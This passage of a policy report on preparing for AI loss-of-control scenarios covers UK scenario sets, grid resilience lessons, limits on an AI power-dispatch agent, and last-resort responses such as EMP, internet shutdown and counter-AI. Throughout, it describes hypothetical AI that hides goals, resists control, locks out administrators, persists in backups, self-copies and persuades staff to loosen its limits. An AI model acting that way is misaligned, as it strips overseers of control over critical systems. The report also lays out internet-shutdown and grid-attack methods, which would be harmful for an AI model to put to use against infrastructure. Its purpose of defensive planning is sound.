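The British government's updated scenarios come very close to it. For the original set, the Government Office for Science combined five uncertainties, each with two extremes, into 32 possible scenarios. Analysts removed the incoherent ones, and experts voted for the five most diverse and informative of the remaining 13. For the June 2026 update, the Office split one uncertainty in two and rewrote the scenarios. Five scenarios are easier to use in a workshop than 32, but the vote may also have removed an odd combination that somebody needed to plan for.

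In "Take-Off", the most extreme of the five scenarios, the leading AI systems outperform experts at virtually every cognitive task from 2029. They have hidden goals acquired during training, resist control and have "significant control over critical systems". The scenario's summary does not make that control irreversible, so a planner would have to add that condition.

The Office published this a month before the 2026 risk register, and 2029 falls well within the register's five-year period. One part of the British government is therefore asking officials to imagine hostile AI controlling critical systems within a few years, while another classes AI as a slow-moving risk. The two documents do not strictly contradict each other, because the Office deliberately gives no likelihoods and a risk needs one to appear on the register's chart.

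In the earlier set, the Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), superintelligence is still only something that researchers fear. Mengesha and colleagues' set includes seven existential scenarios, and half the combinations in its loss-of-control class involve AI that has repeatedly improved itself. However, "existential" is a severity rating, so a scenario can receive it without any AI controlling a power grid.

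| Scenario set | How close it comes to the extreme case | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, earlier set | Superintelligence is a fear | Testing policies |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | Hostile AI has significant control of critical systems | Testing policies, contingency planning |
| Mengesha and colleagues | Seven existential scenarios | Deriving what a government must be able to do |

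None of the three sets treats an AI takeover as the future to plan for, and neither of the government sets turns its worst scenario into a list of capabilities. Mengesha and colleagues derive such a list from their scenarios, which they checked against the Office's five futures. Every scenario could occur in at least two of those futures, if weakened versions count, but only 14% fitted "Slow Burn", in which progress stalls. The list should therefore interest officials who doubt that "Take-Off" will happen, but much less those who are confident of a slowdown.

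The Office left British policy out of its scenarios so that departments could add their own policies, and it invites them to write versions for their sectors. An energy department could start with "Take-Off", decide which control rooms the AI runs and how many engineers can still work without it, and then rate its own capabilities against that scenario. It could do the same with "Slow Burn", assuming that the grid's last manual operators have retired.

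## Keeping essential services running in every scenario

Some measures help an energy department in both the "Take-Off" and "Slow Burn" scenarios. The main no-regret measures are network separation, manual operation, the ability to restart a grid after a total blackout, backup communications, physical shutdown switches, stored spare parts and trained staff. Three failures since 2015 show how well several of these measures work, although no AI was resisting the repairs.

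### Working a grid by hand: Ukraine, 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian electricity companies within half an hour. *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (E-ISAC and SANS, 2016) reconstructs the attack from public sources. The attackers emailed infected documents to office workers, stole passwords and used them to enter the control networks, where they could have spent six months or more studying the equipment. They then used the companies' own control software to open breakers, the switches that connect and disconnect power lines. At one company they disconnected 30 substations.

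The attackers had also prepared to slow the repairs. They erased computers, tampered with backup power supplies, and overwrote the built-in software on the devices that link substations to the control room, which ruined the devices. At one company, thousands of fake calls kept customers from reporting that their power was out.

Staff drove to the substations, switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. Power was back everywhere within three to six hours, according to SANS. But more than two months later, the companies were still running "under constrained operations", NDTV reported.

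Manual operation works only if the switch at the substation physically cuts off remote commands. If the switch only signals the software to ignore them, corrupted software may still carry them out. The power company also needs enough crews. If each substation takes an hour, including the drive, 15 crews would need two hours to restore 30 substations and 20 hours to restore 300. SANS warned that companies that rely more on automation might be unable to restore large parts of their systems manually.

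Better network separation would have made the attack harder. The attackers could reach the control networks from the office networks, apparently with only a password. The strictest form of separation is a data diode, a link with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other, so readings can leave a control network but no command can enter over that link. Engineers still have to bring in updates and laptops, which may be infected.

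The ruined devices show why a company should store spare parts, along with their settings and a clean copy of their software. Crews need radios or satellite phones that don't depend on the public network, as the fake calls show. To guard against an AI that can imitate a dispatcher's voice, crews would also need to agree on codes in advance.

Ukraine is the only one of the three cases with an intelligent opponent. E-ISAC and SANS describe attackers who adjusted their methods to each company's defences. But they rate the effect on the national power system as low, and the published accounts don't describe the attackers continuing to interfere with the crews after the switch to manual operation. An AI might attack every company in the country at once and keep sending the crews forged orders.

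### Repairing computers one at a time: CrowdStrike, 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers and left them unable to restart. Microsoft estimated that it affected 8.5 million machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but computers that couldn't start couldn't download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. Six days later, CrowdStrike's chief executive said that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were back online. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, cites estimated costs of more than $5 billion for American firms and about $13 billion worldwide.

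The speed of such a repair depends mostly on the number of trained people. If each computer takes 15 minutes, 50 technicians need 50 hours to repair 10,000. They also need the recovery keys for any encrypted disks, which they can't retrieve from a crashed server. A power company should therefore keep the keys offline and decide in advance which computers to repair first.

Ordinary backups can fail in the same way as the equipment they replace. If a spare control room runs the same security software as the main one, a faulty update can crash both at the same moment. Separating the networks gives limited protection against this, because updates arrive through a channel that customers deliberately leave open. A company can reduce the danger by trying updates on a few machines first and running its backup on different software.

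The repair was easy in one respect, because the fault stayed the same. CrowdStrike knew what it had changed and could tell everyone how to undo it, but an AI agent could alter the fault as technicians learned to fix it. Stix and colleagues analyse a scenario by Nidhi Kalra and Benjamin Boudreaux in which an AI that protects American computer networks locks out their administrators, then survives in firmware and backups when people take the systems offline. They put the cost at about $13 trillion (range $1.3 trillion to $25 trillion) by scaling up the costs of two hurricanes to the whole United States. That estimate is very rough, but the scenario shows why a utility needs at least one copy of its software that no networked computer can alter.

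### Restarting from nothing: Spain and Portugal, 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by the association of European grid operators, describes a combination of causes, including oscillations and gaps in voltage control, and does not list an attack among them. Voltage rose quickly and generators disconnected one after another.

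Operators then had to carry out a black start, which means restarting a grid that has no power. Most large power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can generate any, so operators begin with a station that can start without outside power, such as a hydroelectric plant. They use it to energise a line and start a larger station, and connect customers in small blocks so that demand doesn't outrun supply. This creates an island, a small working grid. When several islands are running, operators match the timing of their alternating current and join them.

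By 15:30 Spain had eight such islands, according to the trade publication Power Peak Digest. Portugal's transmission grid was fully back at 00:22, nearly 12 hours after the blackout, and Spain's at 04:00, nearly 15½ hours after it. ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, says in its notice *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* that hydroelectric plants and power lines from France and Morocco helped restore power.

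The restart shows that people can restore a very large grid within a day. It is much weaker evidence that they could do so without software, because investigators traced the blackout to electrical problems and not to a loss of the operators' control systems. Planners also can't count on help from abroad if an agent might attack the neighbouring grids on the same day.

Some of the first black-start attempts failed, and certain lines disconnected repeatedly, even though nobody was interfering. An opponent that could disconnect one important line every few hours might keep a restart from ever finishing. Restoring power would also restart any machine the opponent had been running on, so operators would have to choose carefully which buildings to reconnect.

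The final report on the cause appeared almost 11 months after the blackout. Digital Substation, another trade publication, explains that the grid had too few sensors that record oscillations, so investigators could not fully reconstruct the minutes before the power failed. Officials who had to decide within an hour whether they faced a fault or an adversary would need much better records.

### Switching off one machine

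A physical shutdown switch cuts a machine's power or network connection, so it works even if the machine's software ignores commands, as long as someone can reach the switch and the agent isn't also running elsewhere.

Shutting down only the harmful system is hard because, as Jackson points out, many customers' systems run side by side in a data centre, and it is difficult to tell which one is causing harm. Operators who can't tell have to disconnect the whole building, perhaps including systems that hospitals need. Jackson wants operators to build ways to find and isolate a single customer's AI. He also wants local governments to find out now whether they have the authority to disconnect a data centre. Firefighters can clearly cut the power to a burning building, but an official trying to cut the power to a working data centre might have to negotiate with its owners and customers for days.

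### Deciding what an AI may do

The measures so far mostly limit the damage after something goes wrong. Stix and colleagues propose a way to limit it beforehand. Experts don't agree on which abilities would let an AI escape human control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. A utility can't wait for them to agree, but it can choose where to use an AI and what to connect it to. The framework adds deployment context to the affordances (an AI's means of acting) and permissions (what its operators let it do) introduced in the first section:

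- **Deployment context** is the task together with the place where the AI does it. An AI that transcribes old military documents is in a different context from one that helps to select targets. A context is high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe harm and could spread before people had time to respond.
- For each **affordance**, such as an internet connection, the utility asks whether the task requires it and what else the AI could do with it.
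- The utility should grant the fewest **permissions** that the task requires, and weigh the benefit of each against the loss of human oversight.

The utility should also ask whether the AI could persuade employees to give it more ways to act or more permissions. Stix and colleagues would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever their benefits.

An AI that manages an email inbox doesn't need permission to delete messages, because it can tidy the inbox just as well by archiving them, which the user can undo. A utility can look for reversible substitutes in the same way.

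### An AI agent that dispatches power

Suppose a utility that must supply 5,000 megawatts (MW) wants an AI agent to decide how much each power station generates. The numbers here are illustrative.

The utility first assesses the deployment context, which is high-stakes because a mistake in critical infrastructure can spread within seconds. Engineers trace how a bad decision by the agent would affect other systems. They find that a blackout would stop water pumps and phone masts, and might cut the link they would use to correct the agent. They therefore narrow the agent's task to drafting the next day's schedule, which a dispatcher approves, and making only small adjustments during the day.

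The utility next decides which affordances to give the agent. The agent needs readings from the grid, which a data diode can supply, and a separate, narrow link for its adjustments. It doesn't need internet access, because the utility can bring in weather forecasts as files. A filter should let through only numbers, since an attacker could hide instructions to the agent in text. Stix and colleagues leave this kind of hijacking out of their email example, but a utility must guard against it.

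The permissions might look like this:

| | The agent may | The agent may not |
|---|---|---|
| See | Demand, forecasts, fuel prices, loads on lines, available power stations | Passwords, settings of safety equipment, the plan for disconnecting it |
| Change | Output of listed stations, by up to 50 MW every five minutes and 150 MW in all from the approved schedule | Breakers, safety settings, its own limits |
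| Approve | Nothing | Schedules, station shutdowns, power cuts, requests for more access |

Without the 150 MW cap, an agent limited to changing output by 50 MW every five minutes could still change it by 600 MW, or 12% of demand, in an hour. The cap must apply to the sum of all changes, counting increases and decreases alike. Otherwise the agent could raise one station by 600 MW and lower another by 600 MW, which would leave total output the same but might overload the line between them. A separate, simple controller should enforce both limits so that the agent cannot edit them.

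Before approving a schedule, the dispatcher compares it with one from an ordinary program that engineers can inspect. The agent's requests for more access go to engineers outside the control room, who consider them once a month. A dispatcher at three in the morning would be much easier to persuade, especially if the agent claimed that a blackout was minutes away.

Any dispatcher may disconnect the agent without asking a manager. The controller then gradually returns the stations to the last schedule that a person approved, rather than holding them at the agent's last command, which may be the reason the dispatcher disconnected it. The staff switch to a simpler forecast and keep an extra 200 MW in reserve, which costs $96,000 a day at $20 per MW per hour. The approved schedule runs out at midnight, so the staff must be able to write the next one without the agent by then.

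The utility repeats the exercise whenever the supplier updates the model or somebody adds a connection. But the limits will probably loosen. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a short version of the framework, warns that commercial and strategic pressure may erode them as AI becomes more useful. A more capable AI might also get around them, as agents did with weaker restrictions in 2026.

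Stix and colleagues expect this to lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control except a trigger. The trigger could be a conflict between its goals and people's, or an ordinary malfunction. They think society is highly unlikely to stay in that state forever without a loss of control. Their conclusion depends on the risk staying roughly constant. At 1% a year, the chance of a loss of control over a century is 63%. If better safeguards halved that annual risk every ten years, the chance would be about 18%. That is still high, but the reduction gives a utility a good reason to keep improving its limits.

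### Resilience as a national advantage

Jackson argues that governments should treat resilience as a way to compete, as well as a way to stay safe. The "pentathlon" in his title refers to five contests over AI:

- building the most advanced systems
- adopting AI across the economy
- leading the global AI market
- gaining military power
- avoiding a race to the bottom on safety

He finds that the American and Chinese strategies include some measures against AI risk but don't treat the ability to manage that risk as a source of national advantage.

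Jackson starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complex system whose parts affect one another quickly, some failures will combine in ways nobody foresaw, whatever safety devices the designers add. AI agents make such systems faster and harder to predict, so Jackson expects accidents to become routine. Each accident cancels some of AI's benefits, so the country that gains most in the long run will be the one with the most benefits left after losses from accidents, which may not be the one that builds advanced AI first.

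In Jackson's illustration, the runner-up loses 5% less to accidents than the winner. Suppose the winner gains 100 a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents, netting 5. The runner-up starts five years later, gains the same 100 and loses 90.25, netting 9.75. It overtakes the winner a little over ten years after the winner started. But if the winner loses only 50 a year to accidents, the same 5% advantage takes 105 years to put the runner-up ahead. Jackson's argument is therefore strong if accidents use up nearly all of AI's benefits, and weak if accident losses are fairly small. The calculation leaves out harm that the winner's accidents might do to the runner-up during the first five years.

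Most of his resilience measures work before anyone knows whether a person, a hostile state or an AI caused the failure, so his case for them doesn't rest entirely on winning. This suits infrastructure because crews have to restore the water supply long before investigators can identify the cause. He asks utilities to keep the ability to run without AI, limit how fast agents can act, and develop ways to find out quickly what went wrong. His argument justifies these measures without the most extreme scenarios, which he sets aside.

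### Cost, lost efficiency and decay

A company that pays for backups may still lose power because its neighbour has none. Jackson cites research done after the September 11 attacks, which found that this can discourage firms from protecting themselves. Customers also rarely reward a utility for preventing a disaster. Governments will therefore probably have to require some backups or help pay for them.

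Jackson accepts that running without AI is less efficient and that maintaining the means to do so costs money. For the utility in the example, the loss is modest. If the agent saves $96,000 a day by allowing smaller reserves, or about $35 million a year, running without it for one day a month would cost about $1.2 million a year, or 3% of the saving. The objection is much stronger for a factory or port redesigned around AI, which might have no output on a day without it.

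Decay is the most serious of the three problems, because a backup can stop working without anyone noticing. Suppose a generator has a 1% chance each month of developing a hidden fault. After three years without a test, it has a 30% chance of not starting. With yearly tests that repair any fault, the chance never exceeds about 11%. According to Digital Substation, the final report on the Iberian blackout calls for compulsory black-start tests every three years, or after major changes to certain equipment. That may be often enough for machinery, but three years is a long time for a dispatcher to go without practising.

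### Where each measure stops helping

In the table, "beforehand" means that a measure could keep a takeover from becoming irreversible but could not reverse one. Whether it would succeed depends on how well physical defences hold against a superintelligence. Trained staff and manual operation help in the most scenarios, so a utility with little money should probably start with those.

| Measure | Local unauthorised act | Attack directed by humans | Spreading agents | Gradual dependence | Extreme case | It stops helping when |
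|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network separation | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Beforehand | A trusted update or person carries the threat across |
| Manual operation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Beforehand | There are too many sites for the crews |
| Restarting the grid | Seldom needed | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | An opponent keeps disconnecting lines |
| Backup communications | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Beforehand | An opponent can jam or forge messages |
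| Physical switches | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Beforehand | Copies run elsewhere, or people can't manage without the machine |
| Spare parts | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | No | The damage exceeds the stock |
| Trained staff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Beforehand | They retire, or can't tell real orders from forged ones |
| Limits on an AI's access | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Beforehand | The AI gets around them or persuades people to lift them |

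## Measures that only the extreme case would justify

Manual switches and spare parts do little good once an AI has copied itself around the world and nobody can reach all the machines it runs on. A government could then turn to much more destructive responses. It could also try, years earlier, to stop anyone from building such an AI. These measures require such large sacrifices, or carry so much danger, that a lesser threat would seldom justify them.

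In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, written for RAND, Vermeer (2025) examined three last-resort responses and was doubtful about all of them. He assumed that a rogue AI had spread worldwide or soon would, that it posed an imminent catastrophic threat, and that the United States had to act alone at short notice. He told Vox that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities".

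### Electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear warhead that explodes high above the ground sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which induces high voltages in wires below. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna, enough to ruin small components connected to it. The aim would be to destroy the electronics the AI runs on across a huge area within a short time. Vermeer thinks this could work only if four assumptions hold:

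1. The pulse does enough damage to the equipment that matters.
2. The attacker has enough suitable warheads and rockets.
3. The attack hurts the AI more than it hurts people's ability to survive and fight back.
4. Other nuclear powers don't retaliate.

The first assumption is doubtful because buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces it tenfold, so the antenna would receive 50 volts instead of 500. Large data centres may be especially well shielded. Nobody can find out how much damage a pulse would do to them without setting one off.

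The second measure, a nuclear electromagnetic pulse, requires a surprising number of warheads. The pulse from a single explosion can affect more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area gets less than half the peak strength. Only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland, gets more than three-quarters. Covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 explosions. Vermeer's extreme example, covering a tenth of the world's land, or 15 million square kilometres, would take 150. The explosions also have to be spaced out, because each one ionises the atmosphere and the air has to recover before the next. An AI that survived the first few could use the gaps to move its work elsewhere.

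The third assumption looks weak for infrastructure in particular. Long wires pick up more energy than short ones, so the pulse is more likely to bring down the power grid than to destroy a processor inside a shielded building. The AI would lose mains power, but so would hospitals and waterworks. If it had shielded robots or stored backups, it might recover before people did.

Retaliation is an even greater danger. A warhead exploding over another country would look like the start of a nuclear war, and its government might respond with its own nuclear weapons. The United States could explain its plan first, but a government that knew an AI was forging messages would have good reason to doubt the explanation. Vermeer thinks all four assumptions may be extremely unlikely to hold together. He would rather cut the power to a data centre or a region if people know which machines to target.

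### Shutting down the internet

A global shutdown would be meant to stop the AI from copying itself and to keep its copies from working together. Vermeer considers three approaches, which a government could combine.

The first measure is an attack on internet routing. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If the largest backbone companies all withdrew these announcements at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But the United States would need to control nearly all of these companies at the same time, and most are probably based abroad. Monitoring systems would detect the change and might reverse it automatically. A government could also try to misuse the cryptographic keys that authenticate routes, but few networks have adopted the system that relies on them.

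The domain name system is an easier target. It translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers use, and it depends on 13 root servers run by 12 organisations. Nine of the organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Switching off the root servers would have no immediate effect, because other computers keep copies of their records, but most lookups would probably fail after a day. However, the AI could store the numerical addresses, so people would lose far more of the internet than it would.

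The third approach is to disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks meet. There are more than 1,500 active exchange points by one count, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Traffic is concentrated enough that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most of it. Satellites, domestic lines and the private cables of large technology companies would still carry data. Disconnecting everything would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites around the world.

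None of the three approaches works, because the internet has no centre and traffic can take another route when one fails. A partial shutdown could still slow the AI down. If its weights fill one terabyte, sending a copy would take about 13 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second, but 22 hours over a satellite link a hundred times slower. That delay might help defenders who already knew which machines to clean, but it would do little against an AI that had already put copies everywhere it needed them.

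These shutdowns would not remove the AI from any computer. People would have to organise the removal separately, without the internet, while payments, traffic control and parts of the power system were failing because of the shutdowns.

### Using AI against AI

Vermeer also considers two kinds of program that would spread from machine to machine. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves as fast as possible and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would look for the rogue AI on infected machines and delete it.

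Nobody has shown that either would work. Both would have to break into computers that the rogue AI already defends, and the vermin would have to rewrite themselves to keep up with its countermeasures. Vermeer would like them to have a kill switch, but the rogue AI might find and use it.

An AI deployed to hunt the rogue AI may need as much independence as its opponent to win, and people might then lose control of it too. Its main advantage is that its owners could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI might have to rely on stolen computing power. In the extreme case, the hunter would lose this advantage if the rogue AI already controlled the data centres.

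Vermeer suggests using the three responses in layers. Counter-AI would go first, an internet shutdown would then limit any further spread, and an electromagnetic pulse would remain the last resort. The order matters because the counter-AI travels over the same networks as the AI it is hunting. If officials panicked and shut down the internet first, the counter-AI could not use those networks to pursue its target.

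He concludes that existing technical tools may not be effective against an AI that has spread worldwide, although he thinks counter-AI is more promising than the other two tools. He also concludes that countries should coordinate before a crisis, since sudden action by one country is risky and probably insufficient. Because the options for responding look so weak, he considers preventing the crisis all the more important.

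These conclusions apply to a deliberately difficult case. Vermeer left out local measures, such as dividing networks and cutting power to particular data centres, because they have no global reach. Such measures might achieve more than any of his three options if several countries had prepared to take them together.

### An agreement not to build it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, wants governments to stop companies from building a superintelligence until they can do so safely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, describes how this might work. The United States and China would lead a coalition of as many countries as possible, which would restrict both the computing power used in training and the research that makes training more efficient.

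The agreement measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations:

| Operations in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The coalition approves and monitors the run |
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is strict. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about four times that many operations to train. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

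Verification depends on finding the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would trace sales, watch for unusual electricity use, question whistleblowers and carry out surprise inspections. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Inspectors would need continuing physical access at first, because remote checks are still at an early stage.

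By a rough calculation, a hidden group of 16 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, would reach the lower limit in about a week but would need two years to reach the upper one. Anyone trying to reach the upper limit sooner would need many more chips, which inspectors would be more likely to find.

Those limits would soon become useless if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run that needed 10²⁴ operations at the start would need fewer than 10²² after a little over four years, so nobody would be monitoring it. They therefore also want to ban research that advances general AI. They believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, few enough for officials to check compliance through interviews and intelligence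 work.

If a country broke the rules, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then disrupt the project by other means. The halt might last for decades. It could end once researchers had spent years successfully making AI systems safe and had agreed on methods that would work for a superintelligence.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their proposal the world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might leak secrets, and technology companies and financial markets would suffer. They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the powers they would need to track chips and researchers, but argue that a private company with a superintelligence would concentrate power much more, leaving perhaps one to ten people in charge of it.

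Suppose a 20-year halt cost $300 billion a year in lost benefits, or $6 trillion in total, and halved the probability of the extreme case. The earlier sections used 1.8% as a central estimate of that probability and $10 trillion as one possible loss. With those figures, the halt would avert an expected loss of only $90 billion. If the loss were a thousand times greater, the halt would avert an expected $90 trillion, far more than its cost. But at the optimistic probability of 0.03%, it would avert only $1.5 trillion even with the greater loss, which is less than its cost. In this calculation, a halt is therefore justified only if the loss is enormous and the probability isn't tiny. Scher and colleagues assume both, since they start from roughly a 10% chance of human extinction. They also expect a halt to reduce other dangers, such as mass unemployment and misuse of AI, which the calculation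 leaves out.

A common objection is that governments won't agree. Scher and colleagues accept that as of mid-2025 neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to do so, and they propose starting with transparency and building up to the full agreement in stages. A better objection is that the agreement might fail without anyone noticing. A single hidden project could be enough to build a superintelligence, and the people running it would already have shown that they ignore safety rules. Scher and colleagues concede that leaders might have to choose between tolerating that risk and leaving the agreement to build a superintelligence themselves. The danger would be greatest if someone discovered a method that needed few chips, because inspectors would be looking for large numbers of them.

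### Threatening to sabotage it

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, regard a voluntary moratorium as hopeless because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a pause, such as hacking, and countries would break a treaty that had no threat of force behind it. The agreement that MIRI proposes answers part of this criticism by including inspections and penalties, while Hendrycks and colleagues would rely on the threat of force itself.

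*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. If one country tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence, its rivals are in danger whether it loses control of the AI or keeps control and uses it to dominate them. The rivals would therefore disable the project before it was finished. Since each government expects this, none should start one.

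Sabotage could become more severe in stages:

1. Spies find out what the project is doing.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly corrupt training data, damage the model's weights or make chips fail more often.
3. Hackers openly attack a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. Armed forces strike the data centre or its power supply.
5. The conflict spreads to other targets.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect the physical attacks to be unnecessary in most cases. They want governments to tell one another where these steps begin, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyber attack for the start of a war. They also want large data centres to be built far from cities, and countries to agree not to harden them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 so that each remained vulnerable. Hardening would also be slow and expensive. A data centre deep underground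 might take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, and rivals could sabotage it during construction.

Verification would begin with espionage. A government that feared sabotage might then accept inspections to show that a data centre was running only ordinary services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI could inspect the site and report only whether it was breaking the rules. This would protect trade secrets, but both governments would first have to trust the AI.

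Mazarr's RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* argues that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible. Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to have intelligence good enough to justify starting a war, and there is no obvious threshold for when to attack. A country might also hope to finish its superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Mazarr expects progress to come in many small and uneven steps, so there may never be a moment when one side is clearly about to win.

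Mazarr thinks the comparison with nuclear weapons is backwards. Peace in the Cold War rested on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, which made attacking first pointless. Threatened sabotage would instead make attacking first the normal way to enforce the rules. He fears that each side would watch the other with near-paranoia and be ready to act on a misunderstanding.

Other critics point to the same weaknesses. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether sabotage could prevent progress and whether anyone could monitor the limits. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that governments could miss a dangerous project or mistake normal work for one. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one large training run in a hundred is a genuine attempt to build a superintelligence, and spies recognise 90% of genuine attempts but wrongly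 flag 5% of other runs. They would raise about six alarms per hundred runs, and only about 15% of those alarms would be correct.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer critics by pointing out that intelligence agencies already spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when much less is at stake. RAND researchers had called the threat coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country making it would be defending itself, since seeking dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war.

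That reply makes secret sabotage more believable, but it doesn't show that the threat would deter anyone. A project whose training run mysteriously fails may just try again, especially if its engineers blame a bug. An open attack is a clearer warning but carries a greater risk of war. Secret sabotage might even make an AI more dangerous, because someone who corrupts a model's training can't be sure of damaging its abilities without also damaging its safeguards.

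If nobody ever came close to building a superintelligence, this strategy would hold back far less technology than a halt. But it would mean years of mutual suspicion, with rivals keeping hackers inside the computer systems of each other's power stations, and some chance of a war over an ordinary training run. It also wouldn't stop a company from unknowingly creating a dangerous system, because a threat deters only people who know they are approaching the limit.

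Mazarr would replace the threat with public promises not to attack, better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. Resilience for him includes hiding, dispersing and hardening AI facilities, and Frelinger and Mueller likewise want an AI industry that can survive an attack. A planner can't simply combine resilience with sabotage or inspections, because sabotage works only if data centres stay vulnerable, and inspectors can't count chips that a government has hidden.

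### What experts expect from law and policy

Governments could take much milder steps to prevent a catastrophe, but experts doubt that many of these will happen or help. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a RAND study of 24 experts in the United States. Over three rounds in January and February 2025, they assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures for reducing the chance that AI causes a catastrophe through cyber attacks, biological weapons or loss of control.

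The two most promising categories were incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards. Mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors did worst. The experts were unsure whether most measures were desirable or feasible, and by the end they were more sceptical that most were feasible. They thought comprehensive federal action was unlikely within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues therefore recommend steps that don't depend on the federal government, and legal protection for researchers who look for dangerous flaws.

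A halt would be much stricter than the measures that did worst in this study, so the results are discouraging for MIRI. But only 24 people took part, all in the United States, and they answered before the incidents of 2026. A measure can also be popular because it requires little of anyone. Voluntary standards, for example, might be easy to introduce and still do almost nothing to stop a company determined to build a superintelligence.

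### What to prepare and what not to hold

Every measure in this section needs some advance work, but the amount varies greatly. The table separates the cheap preparation from the parts that would be expensive or dangerous.

| Measure | What must exist beforehand | Cheap first step | Danger of holding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulse | Warheads, rockets and understandings with other nuclear powers | A study of when it would be worse than doing nothing | Rivals may see preparation for a nuclear first strike |
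| Internet shutdown | Agreements with network operators in many countries | Contact lists and legal authority | Attackers or a repressive government could use a central off switch |
| Counter-AI | A tested system with its own computing power | Research on sealed networks | It could escape, or someone could steal it |
| Halt agreement | A register of chips, trained inspectors and agreed limits | A draft treaty and trial inspections | Governments could misuse the surveillance |
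| Threatened sabotage | Spies, access to rivals' systems and clear limits | Talks about what each side would treat as an attack | A false alarm could start a war |
| Incentives to disclose risks | Legal protection and someone to receive reports | A reporting scheme | Reports could reveal flaws to attackers |

The halt agreement depends most on timing. Inspectors can't reliably reconstruct where millions of chips went after years without records, and a ban on training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists. A government that thinks a halt is premature could still fund the chip register, which would also help it enforce export controls. This would keep the option of a later halt open without most of the burdens of halting now.

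Electromagnetic pulse deserves the least preparation. The United States already has nuclear weapons, but adapting them for this purpose and rehearsing their use could constantly alarm other nuclear powers, and the response would probably fail. A short study is enough, mainly so that a leader in a crisis doesn't mistake a pulse for an easy solution.

For an internet shutdown, many local switches look safer than one central switch. Each operator could learn how to disconnect its own network, and governments could agree in advance on how they would jointly request this. The response would be slower, but a single stolen password would not be enough to shut down the whole internet.

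Counter-AI is dangerous mostly because it can break into computers and spread by itself. A government could begin with a version that does neither and that owners install on their own machines. This version would be useless on machines the rogue AI had already locked, but it could also find and remove weaker agents, so it would be useful even if the extreme case never happened.

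## Exercising the plan and choosing the signals that change it

Officials can test a plan fairly cheaply by acting out the emergency in a tabletop exercise. RAND has run one on an attack by AI agents that nobody controls. The players could not settle on a response until they knew who had attacked, and they doubted the government had the means to carry out the responses they wanted.

### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

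*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour runs of the exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The players acted as the senior officials who advise the American president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. A total of 50 people took part as players, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

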